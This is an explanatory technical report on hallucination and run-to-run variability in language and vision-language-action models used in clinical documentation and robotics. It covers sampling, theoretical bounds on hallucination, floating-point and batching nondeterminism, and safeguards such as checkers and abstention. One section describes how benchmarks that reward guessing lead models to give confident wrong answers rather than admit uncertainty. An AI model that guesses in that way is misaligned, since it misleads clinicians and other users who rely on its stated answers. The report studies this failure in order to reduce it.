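# Hallucination, Non-Determinism and Output Variability in Foundation Models Used in Healthcare and Robotics

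## What the terms mean and how an output becomes a hazard

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. Multimodal models take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. Hospitals use foundation models to draft clinical notes, summarise records and describe scans. Robotics groups use them to plan household tasks and move arms and grippers.

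Hallucination and non-determinism are weaknesses that matter in both healthcare and robotics. A hallucination is plausible output that the input, the record or the world does not support. Non-determinism means that the same system, given the same input and settings, can produce different outputs on different runs. Either can occur without the other, and a remedy for one may not affect the other.

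### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

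Temperature is the setting that controls how far the pick departs from the most probable token. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, give the usual formula. If z(v) is the score of token v and T is the temperature, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) ÷ Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose a draft note has reached the words "allergic to", and only three continuations are in play: "penicillin" with a score of 2, "latex" with 1 and "nuts" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 "penicillin" rises to about 87%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software simply takes the top token. Lowering the temperature makes "penicillin" a steadier answer. It does not make it a truer one, and if the patient has no allergy, all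 three continuations are wrong at every setting.

Small amounts of randomness add up over a long text. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing the most probable token at each of 200 steps, only about 13% of runs will choose it every time. Choosing a less probable token also changes the text that follows, because the model computes each new token from the earlier ones. During training the model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own output. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2025) report in their survey, *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*, that an early hallucination makes later ones more likely for this reason.

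Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate random draw, but small numerical differences in the scores can remain, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still give different outputs. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and that zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. A hospital that relied on a temperature of zero as its safeguard would need a different safeguard.

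### How a robot model produces movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Some VLAs, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, output movements as tokens, so the account above applies to them with little change. Others output continuous numbers. For example, *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attached a robot controller to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters.

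In their system a vision encoder first converts the camera images into tokens, and the large model processes these together with the instruction. A second network, the action head, takes the resulting features and the current state of the robot. It starts from a block of random numbers and refines them in four steps into an "action chunk", a short series of movement commands. To train it, Yu and colleagues took a chunk A from a human demonstration and some random noise ε, and mixed them in varying proportions:

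A(τ) = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1.

The action head learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, each chunk held 16 commands, and the robot carried out eight before the model computed a new chunk.

Because the model starts from a random block of noise, the same image and instruction can lead to many different movements. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore treat the movement as a function of the situation and the noise. They define the hallucination probability as the chance that a random draw of noise yields a movement that breaks a physical constraint, for instance by passing through a solid obstacle. In such a robot, hallucination and output variability are linked, because the draw that makes movements vary also determines whether a given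 movement is possible. Fixing the noise in advance would make the robot repeatable, but the movement it repeats could still be impossible.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers in medicine and in robotics have each tried to define hallucination. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines it for device evaluation as a plausible error that may be impactful or benign for the task. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to tasks ranging from question-answering to driving and robot control. Theirs covers output that conflicts with constraints, departs from desired behaviour or is irrelevant to the task, yet could pass as well formed.

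| | Granstedt and colleagues, for medical devices | Chakraborty and colleagues, for decision-making systems |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | An error against the truth | A broken constraint, undesired behaviour or irrelevant content |
| Test of plausibility | Whether the error could fool the intended user, who may be an expert, a layperson or an algorithm | Whether the form of the output resembles that of normal outputs |
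| Role of harm | Divides hallucinations into impactful and benign | No separate category; developers set constraints and costs for each task |
| Example | A diagnosis that a record summary wrongly inserts | A plan with a step that the robot cannot perform |

The medical definition emphasizes plausibility because plausible errors are harder to catch. Granstedt and colleagues compare two faulty CT images. One has streaks because the scanner covered only a limited range of angles, and a reader can spot these at once and trace them to the machine. The other came from an AI model that sharpened a low-resolution scan and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. These additions are evident only when compared with a reference image made from complete data. Both errors are impactful, but only the second is a hallucination. A device with fewer harmful errors could therefore still lead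 to worse outcomes for patients if clinicians do not catch the errors that remain.

A drawback of this approach is that the count depends on the reader. A wrong statement may be a hallucination for a patient and an obvious mistake for a specialist, and Granstedt and colleagues leave setting a threshold to later studies. The drawback of the robotics definition is its breadth. A planner that takes five steps where three would do has departed from desired behaviour, so a developer who asked for short plans could count it as hallucinating. Soh and Lim are stricter about movements, counting only physical violations, but they call any sequence of actions that fails to reach its goal a "plan hallucination". By that definition, a robot that reaches for a real cup and misses has hallucinated. Hallucination rates from studies with such different rules are not comparable, even when they are all percentages.

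The definitions all describe plausible output that lacks support in the input, the record or the world. For robots, it makes sense to include actions and plans that the physical scene does not permit. An ordinary missed grasp is then a failure but not a hallucination.

An output can lack support because it contradicts known facts or because it is unfaithful to the source the model had to work from. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a similar split, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, between open-domain hallucinations (false claims made without any source) and closed-domain ones (content that the supplied source does not contain). An output can easily have one fault without the other. If a record lists a dose of 5 mg and the summary gives 10 mg, the summary is unfaithful, even if 10 mg is correct because the doctor raised the dose yesterday. If the record is wrong and the summary copies it correctly,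 the summary is faithful but false. A tool that compares summaries with records will flag the first summary but not the second.

Omission is a separate failure, in which the output leaves out relevant information. If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, a summary with the line "no known allergies" contradicts the record and so contains a hallucination. A summary that never mentions allergies may be just as dangerous, even though every sentence in it is true. A checker looks for hallucinations by tracing each statement in the output back to the source, and for omissions by going through the source and asking what the output should have included. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and a high omission rate, and writing less may lower the first while raising the second.

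### Differences between runs and between wordings

Output variability means any difference between outputs across runs, equivalent wordings, hardware or model versions. Two narrower terms come from measurement science, and the FDA uses both in its draft guidance on AI-enabled medical software. Repeatability is agreement under the same conditions, while reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the tester has stated beforehand. Shyr and colleagues tested diagnostic models for both. They tested repeatability by running the same model many times on the same case with the same prompt and settings. They tested reproducibility by keeping the model and case the same but using five prompts that called for different styles of diagnostic reasoning.

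Sensitivity to wording is a common reason for poor reproducibility, and it does not require randomness. A deterministic system could return one answer whenever a nurse types "short of breath" and another whenever she types "breathless". Because each answer is repeatable, the system would still get a perfect score on a test that only re-ran identical prompts. Granstedt and colleagues note that the measured performance of language models varies dramatically with changes in instructions and prompts, and that models therefore do worse in practice than their test scores suggest.

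Anyone who measures agreement must also decide what counts as the same output. "The diagnosis is meningitis" and "Diagnosis is meningitis" are different strings with the same meaning. Shyr and colleagues point out that two such answers can come from quite different probabilities. The model may have given "meningitis" nearly all the weight in one run and spread the weight evenly over several diagnoses in the other. For a clinician, the decision usually matters most, meaning whether the outputs would lead to the same test, drug or referral.

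### Two systems with the same accuracy

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two weaknesses. Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no diagnostic questions. System A is always wrong on the same 10% of cases and always right on the rest, while System B is wrong on a random 10% of runs of every case. Both are 90% accurate, so running each case once would not distinguish them.

Now run each case five times and take the majority answer. If B's errors are independent of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five runs are wrong:

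10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

B's error falls from 10% to about 0.9%, while A's stays at 10% because all five runs agree on the wrong answer. Repeated runs also help reveal possible errors in B, whose five answers will conflict in about 41% of cases. A's runs give no such warning, and their agreement could reassure a doctor about exactly the patients whom the system gets wrong.

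Real systems probably lie somewhere between the two. Suppose half of a system's errors are fixed, so that it always fails on 5% of cases, and the other half are random and independent. Taking the majority answer from five runs then lowers the error rate from 10% to only about 5.1%. Nearly all the remaining errors are fixed, so more runs will not remove them. Granstedt and colleagues likewise argue that generating several responses and comparing them may raise confidence in an output but cannot prevent hallucination. Evidence from diagnosis also suggests that consistency and correctness are different properties, since Shyr and colleagues found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility.

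### From an invented allergy to a prescription

A false statement in a model's output causes harm only when a person or another system acts on it. Suppose a clinic uses an AI scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. A patient mentions that her sister reacts badly to penicillin, but the draft lists penicillin among the patient's own allergies. The doctor signs the note, and the error enters the patient's allergy list. Months later, the patient goes to another hospital with pneumonia. The prescribing software there warns against penicillin, so the doctor chooses a different antibiotic, which may work less well or have more side effects.

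Software could break this chain before the doctor opens the draft by comparing each statement with the transcript. It must establish whose allergy was mentioned, because a check that only looked for the word "penicillin" would pass the sentence. The doctor can then catch the error before signing. Granstedt and colleagues observe that a wrongly inserted diagnosis is likely to look plausible to everyone except a doctor who knows the patient's history intimately. The doctor who has just heard the patient speak is well placed to notice the error, unlike the one at the second hospital. The clinic could also refuse to add an allergy to the list without a described reaction and a date. Finally, the prescriber can ask the patient what happened when she took penicillin.

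The error was benign on the day of the consultation because nobody was prescribing an antibiotic. Granstedt and colleagues warn that a benign hallucination can become impactful once later care relies on it, and that several low-risk models can form a high-risk system when one feeds the next. Because the model is non-deterministic, a second draft from the same recording might have left the allergy out, but if the clinic generates and keeps only one draft, nobody will see the discrepancy that could have exposed the error.

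### From a missing dishwasher to a moving arm

The robot example comes from *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group from the survey. A robot is told to put the knives in the dishwasher, but the room has no dishwasher. In the kind of system *HEAL* studied, a scene parser first turns the camera image into a list of objects, with the present and possible states of each. A language model combines that list with the instruction and writes goals, such as "knives inside dishwasher". An action planner turns the goals into steps, and other software turns the steps into motion. If the language model invents the dishwasher, the later stages plan and act on an object that is not there. The robot might leave the knives in an empty cabinet or press against a bare wall. This is the researchers' illustration of the danger, not a recorded accident.

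The easiest place to stop this chain is between the goals and the planner, where a program can reject any goal that names an object missing from the parser's list. The goal will still pass if the parser itself reports a dishwasher by mistake. The model may also put a real object to the wrong use. In the *HEAL* experiments, models told to turn on an absent washing machine sometimes turned on the shower instead, and the check would allow this because the shower exists. The correct response was abstention, meaning that the model declines the task or hands it over to a person.

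A feasibility check can come later, when the robot chooses each step. The SayCan system multiplies the probability that the language model gives to a skill by the probability that the robot can carry it out at that moment, then performs the skill with the highest product. An impossible step gets a low score, but because the method only compares the available skills with each other, it can still choose one that is feasible but unsuitable. The last barriers are physical, such as limits on force and speed, collision detection and a person with a stop button.

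Fewer of these options are available when one model does the whole job. ScaleVLA turns image features into movement commands without writing out any goals or plan, so a program has no list of objects to inspect. A safeguard can test the instruction against the scene before the model runs, or test the action chunk for collisions before the robot executes it. Once the arm starts to move, the robot may carry out several commands before the model receives a new image.

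## Mathematical arguments about why models hallucinate

Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training data. But researchers have proved that, for some kinds of facts, a model would hallucinate even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proofs rest on assumptions that may not hold for products used in hospitals or robots, because these products might look things up, check their output or decline to answer.

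Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model with example answers, human ratings or automatic scores. The best-known proofs about hallucination concern base models.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The date of a particular patient's operation would be another. Sums are not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic. The simplest version of their proof makes these assumptions:

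- The training documents are independent samples from a body of text that does not change. Each contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood.
- Plausible false statements far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every statement that did not appear there is equally likely to be true.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

The result also depends on calibration, which is how closely a predictor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to generated text. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text.

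With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, the hallucination rate h then satisfies

h ≥ m − c − 300(F/H) − 7/√n.

Here m is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by the number of documents n; c is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true statements, and H is the number of plausible false ones. Suppose that a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear exactly once, that plausible false statements outnumber true ones by 100,000 to one, and that miscalibration is 0.02. The model must then hallucinate in at least 17% of its outputs (0.2 − 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.17).

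The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is an estimate of how much that data is missing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the training documents contain facts that appear only once, about a fifth of new documents will contain facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model assigns about a fifth of its probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false.

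Kalai and Vempala also showed that the minimum hallucination rate cannot be much higher in general. They described a simple program that repeats facts from its training data most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than m.

The theorem does not explain every kind of hallucination. References to published papers usually appear in many places, so the bound for them should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model is reliable about a drug just because many documents mention it.

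### Judging text and generating it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". It compared generating a valid response with the seemingly easier task of classifying a response as valid or invalid.

Their classification test is half valid text, in the proportions in which it occurs in the training distribution, and half errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. If V is the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, the tester labels a response valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Without prompts, the theorem is

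generation error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration at that threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. It may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The classifier may also reject valid text. A calibrated model must generate low-probability responses about as often as they occur in real text. Valid responses are too few to account for much of that probability, so most of it is on errors.

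A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test, a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong date at least about 19.5% of the time (20% − 2/364).

The same method reproduces the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. The new bound includes a correction term of about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion, so it is weak for small training sets. Miao and Kearns have since tested the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. Their results largely support it, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the 2025 paper.

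Pretraining encourages calibration. If δ were not zero, the model could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Training rewards such improvements, so a well-trained base model should end up with a small δ. Post-training can change this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Multiple-choice questions are a narrower test of calibration than the theorems require, but the result fits the idea that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated.

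Besides missing facts, classification errors can arise because a model cannot represent the pattern. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model has the same input, "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, but a model that uses the whole sentence would.

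### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training should remove many of these errors, and often does. Kalai and colleagues argue that others remain because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess can only help. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

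Their alternative is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it costs 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the latter, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

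Suppose a doctor asks for the highest safe dose of a drug for a patient with kidney failure, and the test sets t at 0.9. An answer that gives the wrong dose then loses 9 points.

| Chance that the model's dose is right | Expected score under ordinary accuracy | Expected score when an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Model answers "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

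A model that is 80% sure should answer under ordinary scoring and abstain under the new rule. If it answered 100 such questions, it would get 80 right and 20 wrong. Ordinary scoring would rate that much higher than abstaining, but the new rule would give it −100 points.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects whether a safety technique appears useful, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The technique reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, but its score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 when errors carried a stated penalty of 1 point. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a technique that improved scores under the penalty.

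GPT-5's score rose even more, from 0.05 to 0.28, when the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it in the questions, so the improvement did not depend on stating the penalty. They argue that stating the scoring rules also lets a model guess when guessing is harmless. When errors carried no penalty, however, they replaced the technique with one that picks the better of two answers, so this part of the comparison did not test abstention.

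The experiment shows which technique each scoring rule favours, but not how much hallucination the old rule causes, because no model was trained under the new one. When the penalty for an error rose to 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the technique and would have done better by never answering. Stating a threshold is therefore not enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

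The rule also treats all errors alike, which is a weakness in medicine. A tenfold overdose and a slightly low dose would both lose 9 points. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They also acknowledge in the 2026 version that users rarely state a threshold. A hospital would have to choose one for them, and a threshold suitable for questions about doses might make the system useless for suggesting possible diagnoses.

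### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the stronger claim that no model, however large or well trained, can be free of hallucination. Their first argument starts with a list of every model that a computer program could enumerate and a list of every possible input. They then define the "true" answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the true answer to the second input as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A model used to check another model's output is on the list too, so they conclude that checking cannot eliminate hallucination.

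Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They show that a model that tries to answer all such questions will be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only a finite number of times, adding a table of corrections would solve the halting problem.

Kalai and colleagues had already answered earlier versions of the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer any question that these cover and otherwise output "I don't know". It would be of little use as a chatbot, but it would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the 2025 paper, also rejects inevitability on the grounds that models can abstain when uncertain.

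The counterexample is convincing because the two sides prove different things. In the halting argument, the model may output only yes or no. In the argument from lists, "I don't know" counts as wrong whenever the true answer is something else. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could refuse, but treat refusal as a sign of incompleteness. Their proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that every model must state falsehoods. The proofs also do not give an error rate for the questions doctors ask, since the "true" answers in the first argument exist only to contradict the models.

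A system that always declines to answer would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A low error rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of questions the system answered.

### Movements that the scene does not permit

A robot model can fail in a way that has nothing to do with missing facts. To isolate this problem, Soh and Lim assume that the model has perfect information about the scene. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a a movement. They define f(s, a) as 1 if the movement respects every physical and environmental constraint from start to finish, and 0 if it does not. If the model π turns the state and random noise Z into a movement, then the probability of action hallucination is

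H(s) = Pr[f(s, π(s, Z)) = 0].

Their broader category, plan hallucination, covers any sequence in which a movement breaks a constraint or the robot does not end in a goal state.

Soh and Lim derive three obstacles. The first arises when safe movements fall into separate groups. In their example, a robot that must pass a kitchen island to reach a microwave can go left or right, but not through the middle.

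Suppose, to simplify, that the noise is a single number z from a standard bell curve, and that z determines how far left or right of the island's centre the robot passes. The island blocks everything within half a metre of its centre. Some values of z send the robot left and others send it right. Because the model's output changes continuously with z, some values in between must send the robot into the island.

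The size of the problem depends on how sharply the output can change with z. If a change of 1 in z moves the path by at most 5 metres, the path needs a range of z at least 0.2 wide to cross the one-metre island. For the robot to use both sides equally often, that range must be centred on the bell curve, from −0.1 to 0.1, where about 8% of draws fall. If the same change in z can move the path by 50 metres, this drops to 0.8%. The 5-metre model could instead shift the dangerous range to between 2.0 and 2.2, where only 0.9% of draws fall, but the robot would then take one of the two routes in just 1.4% of runs.

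The general result covers M safe groups, at least 2W apart, and a model whose output changes by at most L per unit of noise:

H(s) ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q.

The sum runs over the groups, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The term pᵢ is the probability of a movement in group i, counting only noise within the region where the limit L holds, and q is the probability that the noise falls outside that region. More training data would not remove the obstacle as long as the model is continuous and covers several groups. In small simulations with two-dimensional movements, Soh and Lim found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the number of groups. The simulations did not test robots, and a real model may have learned only one route.

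A designer can avoid the obstacle by having a planner choose "left" or "right" before the model generates the movement, which removes the need for a continuous path between the two. But the planner can still choose a blocked route, so part of the risk moves to an earlier stage.

The second obstacle is precision. Soh and Lim describe a grasp on the side of a mug with seven numbers, but good grasps vary only in their height and their angle around the mug. The other five dimensions leave little room for error. Halving the tolerance in each of those five shrinks the target by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, so the model must concentrate its movements about 32 times as densely to keep the same success rate. It can do this by squeezing a wide range of noise into a small range of movements, or by mapping many separate regions of noise to the same movements. This may help explain why many robot models refine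 noise in several steps, since each step can do part of the squeezing. Touch sensors or a separate controller can also correct the final movement.

The third obstacle is the length of the task. Suppose the robot makes 30 decisions, and each has at most a 98% chance of keeping the goal within reach. The robot can then complete the task at most 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the time. Mistakes that it still has time to correct do not count as failures in this calculation. Longer action chunks reduce the number of decisions but make each one harder, because the whole chunk must be valid.

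### From an unaided model to a finished product

A bound on an unaided model's error rate applies to the answers the model generates, so a product that filters those answers can have a lower error rate. Suppose a base model answers 20 of 100 questions wrong. A checker blocks 18 of the wrong answers and mistakenly blocks 4 of the 80 right ones. Users then see 78 answers, of which 2, or about 2.6%, are wrong. The bound on the base model still holds, because the product lowers the error rate by withholding 22 answers, which users must get elsewhere.

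The product could also hallucinate more often than the bound. Kalai and Vempala assume true training data and no misleading prompts, and real systems have neither guarantee. Their rate is also an average over text the model generates freely, whereas a clinic for rare diseases may ask mostly about facts that appear once or never in the training data, where the model is weakest.

Retrieval gives the model a document to work from, such as a drug label or a patient's record. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must add claims that the document does not support, because a checker that can recognise such claims could filter them out. This result is encouraging for record summaries, but only if the checker can tell, for example, whose allergy a patient mentioned. Kalai and colleagues add that a model is still rewarded for guessing when a search finds nothing useful, and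 that searching may not prevent miscalculations.

Soh and Lim analyse a robot planner that proposes plans one at a time, executes the first that a checker accepts, and abstains if it runs out of attempts. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of valid plans and 1% of invalid ones. If a fifth of the proposals are valid, only about 4% of accepted plans are invalid. On a long task where only one proposal in a thousand is valid, about 92% of accepted plans are invalid. Allowing more attempts would reduce abstentions but give the checker more chances to accept an invalid plan.

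Soh and Lim therefore recommend checking partial plans and using the results to guide the search. If the first movement would hit the kitchen island, the planner can discard every plan that begins with it. The robot can also stop to check and replan after each stage. This replaces one long task with several short ones, for which valid proposals are more common.

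## Why the same input can give different outputs

The proofs about hallucination treat a model as a fixed set of probabilities. In practice, the computed probabilities can shift slightly between runs, and the software may then draw from them at random. Some robot models add another random draw when they generate a movement.

### Deliberate sampling

At any temperature above zero, the software picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the draw as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. In the "allergic to" example, at a temperature of 1, "penicillin" covers 0 to 0.67, "latex" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "nuts" covers the rest. The software generates a random number and writes the token whose range contains it, so 0.50 gives "penicillin" and 0.80 gives "latex".

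These numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. Fixing the seed repeats the text only if the probabilities are also the same. If the boundary between "penicillin" and "latex" moves from 0.67 to 0.66, a draw of 0.665 gives "latex" instead of "penicillin".

A seed also has no effect on the rest of a larger system. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it cannot keep a database record unchanged. If an AI assistant reads a patient's record before answering, and a nurse has added a blood result since the last run, the model receives a different input even though the doctor typed the same question.

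### Rounding and near-ties

At a temperature of zero there is no draw, so the text can change only if the scores change. Small changes come from rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of digits. Models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what happens when a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format:

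(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds to 1.0078

0.0016 + (0.0027 + 1) = 0.0016 + 1, which rounds to 1

In the second line, each small number alone is too small to move the total to the next value the format can represent. So (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). The more precise 32-bit format, FP32, gives the same answer for both orders here, but not for every sum.

A model performs a vast number of additions to compute each token's score, and the resulting rounding errors matter most when two tokens nearly tie. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and the answer continued with "know". On another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the answer continued with "have". The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two tokens' scores, which is also the distance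 between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. For scores of that size, a single rounding step could eliminate the lead. Once one token differs, the rest of the two answers can diverge widely.

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processing unit (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. A small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers was the least stable. On a mathematics competition test in BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The full range of each was wider.

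The competition test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers differed in their text, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point, so many of the differences evidently had little effect on the average. Average accuracy can stay steady, though, while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which would matter to individual patients.

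### Other people's requests

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to how a GPU schedules work across its many parallel cores. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes that explanation. Its test program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. Generating text normally requires no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

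The article instead attributes the variation to how servers group requests into batches. When a batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which affects the rounding. A doctor who sends the same prompt at 3 a.m. and at 11 a.m. may get different answers because the server is busier at 11. No information leaks from other people's requests.

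Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but the responses also differed later on. When the engineers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size caused the variation on a single server, but the test did not cover the different GPUs that Yuan and colleagues also compared.

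In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at token probabilities instead of finished texts. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside randomly chosen questions, in batches of 2 to 16, on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei chip. Most probabilities barely changed, but about 1% changed by around five percentage points. The changes were mostly among tokens with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

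The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this pattern. If rounding raises a token's score by 0.1 relative to the alternatives, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while one of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Developers could therefore estimate from a single run how easily rounding could change an answer, by looking for tokens with alternatives of similar probability. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in models of very different sizes, so a larger model is not necessarily more consistent.

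Fu and colleagues also found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found less. The results may conflict because Fu and colleagues measured the effect of changing the other prompts in the batch on a single GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared hardware configurations.

Fu and colleagues conclude that these shifts also matter at temperatures above zero, though they probably matter less there. With a fixed seed, a shift in a token's probability from 50% to 52.5% changes about one choice in 40, whereas two independent draws between equally likely tokens disagree half the time.

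### Different chips and silent updates

Moving a model to another type of chip can also change the order of additions. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three NVIDIA GPU designs at a temperature of zero. Depending on the model and test, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems. The software selects different multiplication routines for each design. The chips' specialised matrix units also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that NVIDIA has not officially documented.

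Their measurements show why long texts often diverge. The top two scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of positions, and changing GPUs typically shifted the gap by about 0.06. If the gap is smaller than this shift at 0.6% of positions, and half of the shifts are in the direction that reverses the order, the top-scoring token will change at about 0.3% of positions. The chance of at least one such change is about 59% in a 300-token note (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰) and 95% in a 1,000-token one.

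Cooper and colleagues also found that one model's standard prompt includes the current date, an easily missed detail that meant tests running past midnight compared different prompts. This produced differences in up to 37.6% of cases that would otherwise have matched.

Users of a commercial model have even less control. OpenAI says it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that providers may also replace a model without changing its name. A hospital's test results from spring may therefore not apply to the system its doctors use in autumn.

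### Noise in robot movements

In VLAs that output movements as tokens, variation has the same causes as in text. Models like ScaleVLA also vary because they start each action chunk from random noise. If the action head refines the noise in four equal steps, each step follows the rule

x(new) = x + ¼ × v(x, τ, scene),

where x is the unfinished movement, v is the predicted direction, and τ records how far the process has gone.

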